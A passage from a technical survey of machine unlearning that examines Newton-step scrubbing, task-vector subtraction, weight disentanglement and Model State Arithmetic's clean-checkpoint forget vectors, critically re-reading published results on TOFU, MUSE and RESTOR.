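Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) derived this correction for data removal in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* and called it "scrubbing". They prove that if both losses are quadratic and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, a single formula turns the model trained on all the data into the retrained one, for any starting weights and any length of training. Once training has converged, the formula reduces to one step of Newton's method on the retain loss, θ_D − H_r⁻¹·∇L_r(θ_D). This is the correction above because ∇L_r(θ_D)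 = −g.

A developer who saved the Hessian of the total loss after training can compute the correction without the retain set, because g comes from the forget set and H_r is the total Hessian minus the Hessian of the forget loss. Real losses are not quadratic, so the correction leaves some error. Golatkar and colleagues hide this error by adding random noise, with more noise in directions where the retain loss is flat. They tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is not quadratic, by training it 100 times with and without the forget set. After scrubbing, the two distributions of weights overlapped almost perfectly.

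*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a later method with the same two parts. The method, by Sekhari and colleagues (2021), takes one Newton step on the retain loss and then adds Gaussian noise.

### Why curvature is costly in large networks

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, or about four million terabytes at four bytes each. According to *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026), the computation needed to solve for H_r⁻¹·g directly grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so doubling the size of the model multiplies the work by eight. The paper instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds H_r⁻¹·g by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by vectors, without storing the matrix.

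An approximation that takes less computation is to keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which has one curvature value per parameter. This would be exact in the two-parameter example, where x and y don't interact. In deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues found the diagonal too inaccurate for a full Newton step. They dropped the step and kept only the noise, using the diagonal to decide how much to add to each weight.

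In one experiment, a small image classifier had to forget 100 pictures of one class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The retrained model misclassified 19.3 percent of the forgotten pictures and none of the retain set. The noisy model misclassified a similar share of the forgotten pictures, 23.3 percent, but also 8.0 percent of the retain set. It misclassified 19.8 percent of new pictures, compared with 14.6 percent for the retrained model. The deep-network results are therefore evidence about adding noise, and give little indication of how well the exact correction would work in deep networks.

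K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is more accurate than the diagonal approximation. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature by a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Inverting the two matrices separately gives the inverse of the product. According to *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026), for a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the storage needed for these matrices grows with d_in² + d_out², and the computation needed to invert them grows with d_in³ + d_out³. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full Hessian would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 32 million in total.

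*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) uses K-FAC to take such a curvature-corrected step in language models. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature for the usual losses. Negative curvature would make the correction push the model in the opposite direction to the one intended.

### Models that fit all their data

The correction also depends on g containing useful information, and Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) show in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that it may not. A model with more parameters than it needs can fit every training example perfectly. With squared error, for instance, this minimizes the loss on every example, so every gradient is zero. They prove that any method that shifts the weights by a matrix times these gradients leaves the trained model unchanged apart from any noise it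 adds, however well the matrix is chosen.

Consider a model with weights (a, b) that predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂. The retain set has one example, with input (1, 0) and answer 1, and the forget set has one, with input (0, 1) and answer 1. Training on both gives θ_D = (1, 1). Retraining from (0, 0) on the retain example alone gives θ_R = (1, 0), because that example has x₂ = 0 and training on it doesn't change b. At θ_D both losses are zero, so g = 0 and fine-tuning the final model on the forget set produces a zero vector. Fine-tuning a clean checkpoint at (1, 0) on the forget set produces the vector (0, 1), and subtracting this from θ_D with α = 1 gives exactly θ_R.

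In this example, every point (1, b) fits the retain set perfectly, including θ_D itself, so minimising the retain loss is not enough to define the retrained model. Block and colleagues also require the retrained model to be the simplest of all the models that fit the retain set, for instance the one with the smallest weights. Their method searches for that model by moving only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the outputs on retain examples unchanged. For linear models, they prove that the method finds it exactly.

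The gradient of the −log p loss used for language models and classifiers never quite reaches zero, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. It does describe the limit they approach as they memorise their data.

### Short training and near-linearity

Subtraction with α = 1 is also exact, whatever the curvature, if joint training, retraining and fine-tuning each take one full-batch step from the same clean checkpoint. Let g_r and g_f now be the gradients of the retain and forget losses at that checkpoint. Joint training moves the weights by −η(g_r + g_f). The forget vector is −η·g_f, and subtracting it leaves −η·g_r, which is the step that retraining takes. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* proves the corresponding result for addition, that the sum of several one-epoch task vectors equals the weight change from one epoch of joint training on all the tasks.

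With two steps on quadratic losses, the edited model misses θ_R by

η²(H_r·g_f + H_f·g_r).

Subtraction misses the retrained weights because each data set changes the other's gradient during joint training. In the two-parameter example, starting from (0, 0), the error is η²·(−9, −1), so subtraction overshoots nine times as far in x as in y. The retain set's gradient opposes movement most strongly in x. For feed-forward networks, *On Task Vectors and Gradients* gives an upper bound on the corresponding error from adding task vectors, and that bound grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs.

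The miss is zero if H_r·g_f and H_f·g_r are both zero, meaning that neither loss curves along the other's gradient. The model with weights (a, b) meets this condition because the retain example involves only a and the forget example only b. In a real network, almost every weight affects almost every output, so a condition on the outputs is more useful.

One popular explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's output is nearly a linear function of them:

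f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

where θ₀ is the model before fine-tuning and τ is the task vector. If this held, subtracting τ would change every output by the same amount as adding it, in the opposite direction. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the explanation on the CLIP image models by replacing each network with its linear approximation. They added the vectors of eight tasks to the smallest model, and average accuracy on those tasks was 71.4 percent for the real network but only 57.1 for the approximation. The real network therefore relies on nonlinear effects.

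For subtraction, however, linear models did better. The table shows average accuracy on the unwanted task and, as a control, on ImageNet.

| Model and vector | Smallest CLIP: unwanted task | Smallest CLIP: ImageNet | Largest CLIP: unwanted task | Largest CLIP: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no edit | 48.4% | 63.4% | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary network, ordinary vector | 24.0% | 60.7% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
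| Linear approximation, ordinary vector | 14.8% | 60.3% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Linear approximation, fine-tuned as such | 10.9% | 60.8% | 7.9% | 72.5% |

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic needs a weaker property than linearity, which they call weight disentanglement. For a single subtracted vector, it requires

f(x; θ₀ − α·τ) = f(x; θ₀) for every input x outside the task.

The model's outputs on inputs that belong to the task may change in any way, linear or not. The researchers estimated how far CLIP falls short of this property by counting the predictions for one task that change when they also add another task's vector. Few predictions changed when the vectors were scaled by small factors, but many did once the factors exceeded 1. A network needs pre-training to acquire the property. In randomly initialised networks of the smallest type, fine-tuning raised accuracy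 on single tasks to 48.5 percent on average, but a model with all eight task vectors added scored 5.5 percent, about the same as an untrained one.

It is less clear why pre-training has this effect. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a certain condition is sufficient for disentanglement and shows that it also makes a network's weight vectors orthogonal to each other. The condition is too hard to enforce directly, so the proposed method, OrthoReg, encourages orthogonality instead.

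Weight disentanglement guarantees only that an edit does no damage outside the task. It doesn't determine what the model should do on the forget set, which depends on what the model learns from the retain set about similar inputs. It also assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common. This holds for satellite images and handwritten digits, but one customer's records may look just like another's.

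### Proved conditions for a small Transformer

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* proves conditions under which task vectors are effective in a nonlinear network, without assuming that the network behaves linearly. The network is a Transformer, the architecture of most language models, with one layer and one attention head. Each task assigns one of two labels to a list of tokens. Some tokens carry a pattern μ or its opposite −μ, and the more frequent of the two decides the label. The other tokens are irrelevant. Training uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the model is right by a sufficient margin.

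Let τ_k be the vector of a task to keep, τ_f the vector of a task to forget, and ρ the inner product of their patterns, which lies between −1 and 1. The edited model is θ₀ + τ_k + λ·τ_f, so a negative λ means subtraction. The edit counts as a success if the loss stays low on the first task and is above a fixed constant on the second. The theorem guarantees this in three cases:

- If the tasks are unrelated (ρ = 0), any λ of zero or below works, although the loss on the kept task may grow slightly with the size of λ.
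- If they are contradictory (ρ < 0), λ must be negative but no lower than a limit of order −1/ρ².
- If they are aligned (ρ > 0), the guarantee covers only tasks that are not too similar, with λ between zero and a small positive number.

The theorem shows that subtraction can leave the kept task intact while performance on the task to forget is poor, but not that subtraction turns a model trained on both tasks into one trained on the kept task alone. At λ = 0, the model is θ₀ + τ_k, which has never trained on the task to forget. It is therefore already the retrained model, and it counts as a success in both the unrelated and the aligned case.

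An experiment with coloured digits shows the difference. The model must decide whether a digit is odd or even, and colour is a clue that may agree or conflict between the two tasks. The researchers chose the λ that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the tasks.

| Relation between tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on task to keep | Accuracy on task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% |
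| Aligned | 0 | 95.20% | 90.51% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% |

The researchers treat the aligned case as a failure because no λ lowers accuracy on one task while preserving it on the other. That is a fair description for a concept-level request, but for a data-level request, the correct accuracy on the second task is 90.51 percent, which is what a model trained only on the first task scores.

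The theory also fits the Harry Potter experiment from the previous section. The vector in that experiment came from the language model Phi-1.5 before it was trained on the novels. At full scale, the overlap between the edited model's continuations and the original text fell by 37 percent for the first Harry Potter book, 35 percent for the second and 15 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*, the least closely aligned of the three.

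### The retrained model is not a single point

Each of the quadratic examples has one lowest point, so an edit's distance from θ_R is meaningful. In a neural network, θ_R varies between retraining runs, and Tang and colleagues measured by how much. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with five classes of trees as the forget set. For each model, they computed the change in weights since the start of training. They defined the relative error as the distance between this change and the retrained model's change, divided by the length of the retrained model's change, and averaged it over the layers. A value of 0 means the weights are identical.

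| Model compared with the retrained one | Relative error, pretrained start |
|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.718–0.731 |
| Trained model, no edit | 0.751 |
| UNMERGE, three versions | 0.750–0.754 |
| Random Label | 0.823 |
| SalUn | 0.908 |

UNMERGE is the layer-by-layer method by Tang and colleagues, while Random Label and SalUn train the model on wrong labels for the forget set. The unedited model, which still recognises trees, is almost as close to the retrained model as a second retrained model is. Nearly all of the distance therefore comes from the randomness of training rather than the influence of the forget set. A perfect edit could leave the relative error at about 0.72, compared with 0.75 for no edit.

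These figures are for networks that all started from the same pretrained weights. When training started from scratch, the relative error between retrained models was 1.54 to 1.67, and the unedited model's error, 1.58, fell within that range. The changes in weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.005, so distance in weight space gave no information about removal.

Golatkar and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by comparing runs with the same random seed. Their edit has to bring each trained model close to the retrained model that shares its starting weights and data order. This works if training is stable, meaning that a small change in the data changes the final weights only slightly. They start from pretrained networks partly to make training more stable.

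For most purposes, closeness therefore has to be judged by behaviour, and Ren and colleagues define the goal for language models by output distributions alone. Tang and colleagues also compared outputs, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every label. When training started from a pretrained model, their best version of UNMERGE had a divergence of 5.29 from the retrained model on the forget set, against 5.89 to 6.62 for Random Label, SalUn and a gradient-ascent method. When training started from scratch, the figures were 2.89 against 4.89 to 5.21. Measured by weights, the same version was indistinguishable from no edit in the pretrained case.

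Some of these differences would not show up in accuracy alone. Another version of UNMERGE came within 0.12 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, but its divergence there was 7.15, the highest of any method tested. Tang and colleagues attribute this to too large a scale, and recommend using the whole output distribution to choose α when a suitable reference is available.

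## Measuring the vector from a checkpoint that predates the data

A model that has already learned the forget set has little left to learn from it, so further training on the set produces a vector that only weakly reflects the set's influence. Model State Arithmetic (MSA) instead fine-tunes a copy of the model saved before the forget set entered training, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the final model. Rezaei and colleagues presented the method at the machine learning conference ICLR in April 2026 and introduced the term "forget vector" for a direction in weight space.

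### The procedure

Developers of large models save the weights at intervals during training, mainly so that they can resume after a hardware failure. MSA uses one of these checkpoints to measure the forget vector.

1. Choose a clean checkpoint, with parameters θ_C.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it on the forget set, which gives θ_1. The forget vector is v_f = θ_1 − θ_C.
3. If retain data is available, fine-tune another copy of θ_C on a sample of it, which gives θ_2. The retain vector is v_r = θ_2 − θ_C.
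4. Compute the edited model θ_D − α·v_f + β·v_r for several values of α and β, and keep the one that does best on validation questions.

Rezaei and colleagues trained for five epochs to get each vector on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. They used a retain sample of the same size as the forget set, so the amount of computation does not grow with the rest of the training data.

The developer must also know when the model was first trained on the forget set, in order to tell which checkpoints predate it. Rezaei and colleagues recommend that developers keep an index of this. Outsiders can apply the method only to models with public checkpoints, such as the OLMo and Pythia families.

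### Why a clean checkpoint should help

Rezaei and colleagues prefer a clean checkpoint because they expect the final model's existing knowledge to make the vector noisy and biased. Their evidence is that models edited with a vector from the clean checkpoint perform better.

The idea of returning to earlier weights is older, and its original derivation shows what such a vector captures. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, expanded the sequence of training updates around the starting weights w_0. Suppose training takes one step on example 1 and then one on example 2. To second order in the learning rate η, the result is

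w_2 ≈ w_0 − η·g_1 − η·g_2 + η²·H_2·g_1,

where g_1 and g_2 are the gradients of the two examples at w_0, and H_2 is the Hessian for example 2. To remove example 1, Thudi and colleagues add η·g_1 to the final weights. This takes a single gradient, but it has to be the gradient at w_0, not at the final weights. The correction leaves the term η²·H_2·g_1, which is the effect of example 1 on what the model later learned from example 2. A long training run has many such terms, and computing them all can cost as much as the training itself.

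Adding η·g_1 is the same as subtracting a forget vector measured with one step of fine-tuning at a clean checkpoint. MSA takes many steps, so its vector also reflects the curvature of the forget loss, but not the interaction with the rest of the training data. Thudi and colleagues tested their version on image classifiers and a film-review classifier. They also changed the training objective to keep the weights closer to their starting point, which makes the leftover terms smaller. Rezaei and colleagues apply the idea to finished language models whose training they did not modify.

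A clean checkpoint does not help every unlearning method. Rezaei and colleagues took five competing methods, computed each one's update on a clean checkpoint and added it to the final model. One was NPO, a form of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the unwanted answers become less likely. On TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its retain score fell from 0.92 to 0.71. The model also lost retained knowledge with the other four methods. This is unsurprising, because a clean model has nothing to unlearn. Pushing it away from answers it never knew does not show how learning them changes the weights, as training it on the forget set would.

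### Why not use the old checkpoint itself?

Releasing a clean checkpoint instead would discard the great deal of knowledge and skill the model acquired afterwards, which Rezaei and colleagues argue unlearning should preserve. One of their checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B was trained on only 500 billion of the roughly 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's pretraining. A developer could also resume training from the checkpoint without the forget set, but the compute required would depend on how much data came afterwards.

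This answer does not apply to the main experiment on RESTOR, where the last stage of training uses only false passages, so the checkpoint just before it is the retrained model. A developer in this position could delete the damaged model and keep the checkpoint. The test is also nearly circular, because fine-tuning that checkpoint on the false passages almost repeats the last stage. If it repeated that stage exactly, subtracting the resulting vector with α = 1 would return the checkpoint, whatever the network's curvature.

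In *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning*, an earlier version of the paper, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding design. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model first on the TOFU authors and then on the false passages, and computed the forget vector from a checkpoint that predated both. That checkpoint had not been trained on the TOFU authors, so releasing it would have meant losing the final model's knowledge of them.

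| Model | Accuracy on RESTOR | Probability of correct TOFU answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on TOFU and false passages | 32.14% | 0.44 |
| Vector from the final model | 35.30% | 0.42 |
| Vector from the model before instruction tuning | 43.61% | 0.62 |
| Vector from the instruction-tuned model | 46.08% | 0.77 |
| Trained on TOFU only | 46.18% | 0.87 |

With the better of the two clean checkpoints and no retain vector, the edited model recovered almost all of the lost facts and most of what it had learned about the TOFU authors. This is the best evidence that the method can remove one stage of training and keep another.

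### Results on larger models

For the published version, Rezaei and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The table compares a vector from the checkpoint just before training on the benchmark's data with the negated task vector, which comes from the final model. The TOFU task is to forget 20 of the 200 authors, and the recover score measures how often the model's answers about those 20 match the retrained model's. MIN-K% is a membership inference attack based on the least likely words in a text, and the table gives its AUC on the Harry Potter novels in MUSE.

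| Test | Before | Clean-checkpoint vector | Negated task vector | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTOR accuracy, Llama | 44.31% | 63.95% | 44.50% | 64.80% |
| RESTOR accuracy, OLMo | 37.60% | 47.80% | 38.47% | 49.76% |
| TOFU recover score, Llama | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| TOFU recover score, OLMo | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| TOFU retain score, Llama | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| TOFU retain score, OLMo | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
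| MUSE MIN-K%, OLMo | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The vector from the clean checkpoint did better in every row except one, where the two vectors tied. On TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues also tuned both α and β for the negated task vector, so the two methods differ there only in the starting point for fine-tuning. On RESTOR, where a clean checkpoint makes the task easy, the negated task vector did almost nothing. This fits the view that a model that has already learned the data yields a poor vector.

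Because the RESTOR test with the preceding checkpoint is nearly circular, results from older checkpoints are more informative. For Llama, Rezaei and colleagues also computed a vector from the base model, the version before instruction tuning. This vector raised accuracy to 59.40 percent, about three quarters of the way from the damaged model's accuracy to the retrained model's. The best competing method on this test reached 49.19 percent. It was SatImp, an unlearning method that gives some words more weight than others in its loss.

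The advantage over the negated task vector depends on the size of the forget set. These are the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the three TOFU tasks:

| Authors to forget | Recover score: clean checkpoint | Recover score: negated task vector | Retain score: clean checkpoint | Retain score: negated task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
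| 20 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

The negated task vector worked about as well as the vector from a clean checkpoint when there were two authors to remove, since a gap of 0.05 is only two questions out of 40. But with 20 authors to remove, it erased more than half of the model's knowledge about everyone else. A developer with a small removal request may therefore gain little from searching for a clean checkpoint, at least on data like this.

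All the TOFU scores also depend on how Rezaei and colleagues chose α and β. They set aside 15 percent of the evaluation data, tried up to 25 combinations and kept the one with the highest geometric mean of several scores:

(utility² × forget × recover² × retain × (1 − extraction strength)²)^(1/8)

The recover score requires the retrained model's answers, which a developer who needs a forget vector doesn't have. Rezaei and colleagues tuned the rival methods with the same formula, and on the small Llama model they tried more settings for those methods than for subtraction, between 30 and 60. The comparison between methods is therefore reasonable, but the scores show what subtraction can achieve at a well-chosen scale, which a developer would have to find by other means. There is no obvious single default, because in the 2025 version the best α for one clean checkpoint was 3.5 with two authors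 to forget and 1.5 with 20.

### How old the checkpoint can be

Checkpoints are often far apart, so the last one saved before the model trained on the forget set may be much earlier in training. The gradient of the forget loss at that checkpoint differs from the gradient at the point where the model trained on the data. To a first approximation, the difference is the Hessian of the forget loss times the change in the weights between the two points, so an older checkpoint should give a worse vector.

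Rezaei and colleagues tested this with five checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They added each benchmark's data after about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the oldest checkpoint came about 3.5 trillion tokens before the data.

| Tokens seen by the checkpoint | RESTOR accuracy | TOFU recover | TOFU retain | MUSE knowledge of retain set | MUSE PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 45.67% | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.51 | +56.38% |
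| 2,207 billion | 46.21% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | +74.05% |
| 3,691 billion | 47.27% | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.63 | +27.63% |
| 3,859 billion | 47.64% | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.59 | +23.45% |
| Immediately before | 47.80% | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.65 | +14.67% |
| Retrained model | 49.76% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0% |

Results on RESTOR were the least sensitive to the checkpoint's age. The vector from the oldest checkpoint still restored two thirds of the lost accuracy, compared with 84 percent for the newest. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements about famous people produce a distinctive vector, which remains usable far from the checkpoint where it was measured.

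On TOFU, the three newest checkpoints were about equally good, so a checkpoint 300 billion tokens old was as useful as one from just before the data. With 400 questions, the standard error of a recover score is about 0.025, so the differences between 0.42 and 0.45 mean little. The oldest checkpoint did worse, and editing with it also lowered the model's score on the remaining authors from 0.94 to 0.64. On MUSE, the two oldest checkpoints both left the model with noticeably less knowledge of the retain set. The one from 2,207 billion tokens did worse than the older one from 500 billion, so age was not the only factor. Different choices of α and β may explain the difference.

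The 2025 version contains a similar test on the smaller OLMo-2-1B, with an even older checkpoint. The task was again to forget 20 TOFU authors, and the data was introduced after 3,985 billion tokens of training. A forget quality below 0.05 counts as a failure.

| Tokens seen by the checkpoint | Forget score | Recover score | Retain score | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,964 billion | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
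| 3,146 billion | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2,098 billion | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,049 billion | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 210 billion | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| NPO, no checkpoint | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The vector from the checkpoint at 210 billion tokens, about 5 percent of the way through pretraining, failed. The edited model still gave the true answer to most questions about the authors it was supposed to forget. Its retain score was the highest in the table, presumably because the edit changed so little. Rezaei and colleagues describe the decline among later checkpoints as modest. This is true of the recover score, which was still 0.44 at 1,049 billion tokens, but forget quality already failed at 2,098 billion. Judged by forget quality, only checkpoints from the last quarter or so of pretraining worked, and NPO, which needs no checkpoint,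 did better than any of the older checkpoints.

The University of Maryland's news article on the research, *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*, says the method remained effective with checkpoints saved very early in training. The RESTOR results support this, but the TOFU and MUSE results do not. The article also says the method leaves the rest of the model intact, yet OLMo-2-7B's retain score on TOFU fell from 0.94 to 0.82 with the newest checkpoint.

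### What the retain vector contributes

A retain vector is meant to protect knowledge that the subtraction might damage. In the 2025 experiments, however, it mainly improved the forgetting. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Llama checkpoint when the task was to forget 20 authors.

| Model and edit | Forget score | Recover score | Retain score | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
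| 1 billion parameters, both vectors | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 1 billion parameters, forget vector only | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 billion parameters, both vectors | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 8 billion parameters, forget vector only | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.029 |

In the smaller model, leaving out the retain vector hardly affected the retain score, but forget quality dropped from 0.47 to below 0.000001. It dropped just as steeply when Rezaei and colleagues trained the model on TOFU for seven epochs instead of three. In the larger model, the effect was weaker but still turned a pass into a fail.

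The two vectors probably have a large component in common. Fine-tuning on any TOFU authors teaches the model to write short biographical answers in a certain style, and it learns this whichever authors it sees. Let s be that shared component, and let u_f and u_r be what is specific to the forgotten and the remaining authors, so that v_f = s + u_f and v_r = s + u_r. The edit is then

−α·v_f + β·v_r = −α·u_f + β·u_r − (α − β)·s.

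With a forget vector alone, β is zero and the model loses α times the shared style s. To limit this damage, α has to stay low, which also limits how much of u_f the edit removes. A retain vector cancels most of the shared part, which allows a larger α. The values that Rezaei and colleagues selected for the smaller model fit this account. They used α = 1 for the forget vector alone and α = 1.5 with a retain vector at β = 1, so the second edit subtracts only half of s. Because both α and β changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding the retain vector at a fixed scale.

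Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the method remains effective without retain data. Their results support this for general usefulness, for RESTOR and for the smallest TOFU task, where forget quality fell only from 0.77 to 0.58. But when the TOFU task is to forget 20 authors, the method is not effective without retain data if the standard is the retrained model.

### How close the edited model comes to the retrained one

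A recover score of 0.42 means the edited model's answers matched the retrained model's on fewer than half of the questions about forgotten authors. But the gap between 0.42 and 0.99 is hard to interpret, because the retrained model's answers are guesses about people who don't exist. One question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain day in 1930, and the answer in the data set is Moshe Ben-David. The retrained and edited Llama models both named Yehuda Amichai, a real Israeli poet, but another retrained model might easily have guessed someone else.

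The retrained model scores 0.99 because GPT-4o, the judge, is comparing its answers with themselves. A second model retrained with a different random seed would give a fairer ceiling, but Rezaei and colleagues do not report one. Some evidence suggests its score would be far below 0.99. In two experiments where the model also trained on ordinary web text, a draft of their paper lists recover scores of 0.45 and 0.52 for the retrained models, while the published version lists 0.98 for both. But the published table marks an edited model's score of 0.45 as at least 100 percent of the ideal, which is consistent with the draft's figure and not with 0.98. If the draft compared two separately retrained models, a method that scores 0.45 may already be near the practical limit.

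Forget quality avoids this problem because it compares distributions of probabilities rather than individual guesses. Its results for MSA are mixed. In the published version, clean-checkpoint vectors passed the 0.05 threshold in five of eight cases on Llama models. Neither the base model nor the instruction-tuned one was consistently the better source. With 10 authors to forget, the base checkpoint scored 0.33 and the instruction-tuned one 0.0043, but with 20 authors they scored 0.02 and 0.28, respectively. Rezaei and colleagues moved this measure to an appendix because they found it highly sensitive. A bad edit can also score well. The negated task vector that halved the model's knowledge of the remaining authors had a forget quality of 0.86.

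The edits of OLMo-2-7B overcorrected on privacy. The acceptable range for PrivLeak on MUSE is −5 to +5 percent, but all five checkpoints gave values above it, from 14.67 to 74.05 percent. The novels therefore looked less like training data than they would for a model never trained on them. (The value of 23.45 percent for the checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens may be wrong, because its MIN-K% score of 0.23 implies about 40 percent, and the two figures agree in the other rows.) The negated task vector gave −84.30 percent, so the novels were still easy to detect as training data.

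The tuning probably contributed to the overshoot. Rezaei and colleagues chose α and β on MUSE by maximising a score that includes the factor 1 − MIN-K%. This factor keeps growing as the attack's AUC falls to zero, although the right target was the retrained model's 0.45. Their tables have the same bias because they count any value below the retrained model's as a full success. A developer who tuned for an AUC near 0.5 might get a better result from the same vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a vector from the base model, PrivLeak was −1.37 percent, which is within the accepted range and much closer to zero than any other method's result.

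Other methods did better on some measures. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the forget set, had a forget score of 0.92 and a retain score of 0.94 on TOFU with OLMo, compared with 0.84 and 0.82 for the newest clean checkpoint. Its recover score was only 0.08, because the resulting model often refused to answer questions about the forgotten authors. Rezaei and colleagues point out that such a refusal can reveal who was in the forget set. On these figures, RMU would be the better choice for a concept-level request, where refusing to answer is acceptable. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, had a PrivLeak of −9.47 percent on MUSE with OLMo, closer to zero than any of the five checkpoints, but it lowered the model's knowledge of the retain set from 0.62 to 0.45.

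### When the model saw the data

In nearly all of these experiments, the forget set was part of the last data the model was trained on. Rezaei and colleagues defend this choice by citing evidence that recent data is the hardest to remove. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five language models on the same four data sets and varied only the position of the forget set, which contained refusals of unsafe requests. They then applied three unlearning methods. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot most slowly when the forget set came last.

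This evidence does not carry over to vector subtraction. All three methods in that study, gradient ascent and two of its variants, raise the loss on the forget set step by step, starting from the final model. In a linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that such steps magnify any difference caused by the order of training. If two models differ by Δ before gradient ascent, then after t steps they differ by

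(I + M)^t·Δ,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forget set and the learning rate. In a direction where M multiplies by 0.1, the difference grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. Subtracting the same forget vector from both models leaves their difference at exactly Δ. For MSA, recent data may even be the easiest case, since the clean checkpoint and the final model are then close together in weight space.

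Rezaei and colleagues ran two small tests in which the forget set was not simply the last data the model trained on. Both used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the task of forgetting 20 authors. In the first, the model trained on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. A vector measured from a checkpoint before TOFU gave a recover score of 0.45 and a forget quality of 0.70. A vector measured from the checkpoint between TOFU and C4, which had already been trained on the forget set, gave a recover score of 0.37 and a forget quality of about 10⁻⁹. The C4 training had also removed much of the TOFU knowledge. Before any edit, the model failed to give the true answer to 48 percent of the questions about the forgotten authors, compared with 5 percent in the standard setting.

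In the second test, the model was trained on TOFU, then on C4, then on TOFU again. Vectors measured from the two checkpoints before the first exposure worked about as well as in the first test, with forget quality of 0.37 and 0.64. All three later checkpoints failed on that measure, including the one from just before the second exposure. A checkpoint therefore has to predate the first exposure to the data, not just the most recent one.

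Twenty million tokens are about five millionths of OLMo's pretraining data, so these tests are little evidence of how MSA would handle a web page that appeared halfway through pretraining, with trillions of tokens still to come. No one has tested MSA on a request to remove such a page. Popular text is a harder case because copies can appear throughout the training data. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the MUSE books may overlap with the models' pretraining data, in which case even their oldest checkpoint may not have been fully clean. If the first copy of a text appears early in pretraining, the only clean checkpoints are very old ones, and those gave the worst results on TOFU.

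## Combining and filtering several forget vectors

The vector produced by fine-tuning on a forget set depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the random distortion of the training images. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) tried many such settings on the smallest CLIP image model. After subtraction, accuracy on the unwanted task varied by up to 15 percentage points, and settings that did little damage to other tasks tended to remove little of the unwanted one. Engineers usually train several candidates, test them all and keep the best, but NegMerge uses all of them.

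### Keeping the entries that agree in every run

1. Fine-tune 10 to 30 copies of the model on the forget set, each with different settings.
2. Subtract the original weights from each copy, which gives one forget vector per copy.
3. Compare the vectors entry by entry. Where all of them have the same sign, take the average. Where any sign differs, write zero.
4. Scale the merged vector by α and subtract it from the original model.

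Here are three invented vectors with four entries each.

| Vector | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Run 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Run 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
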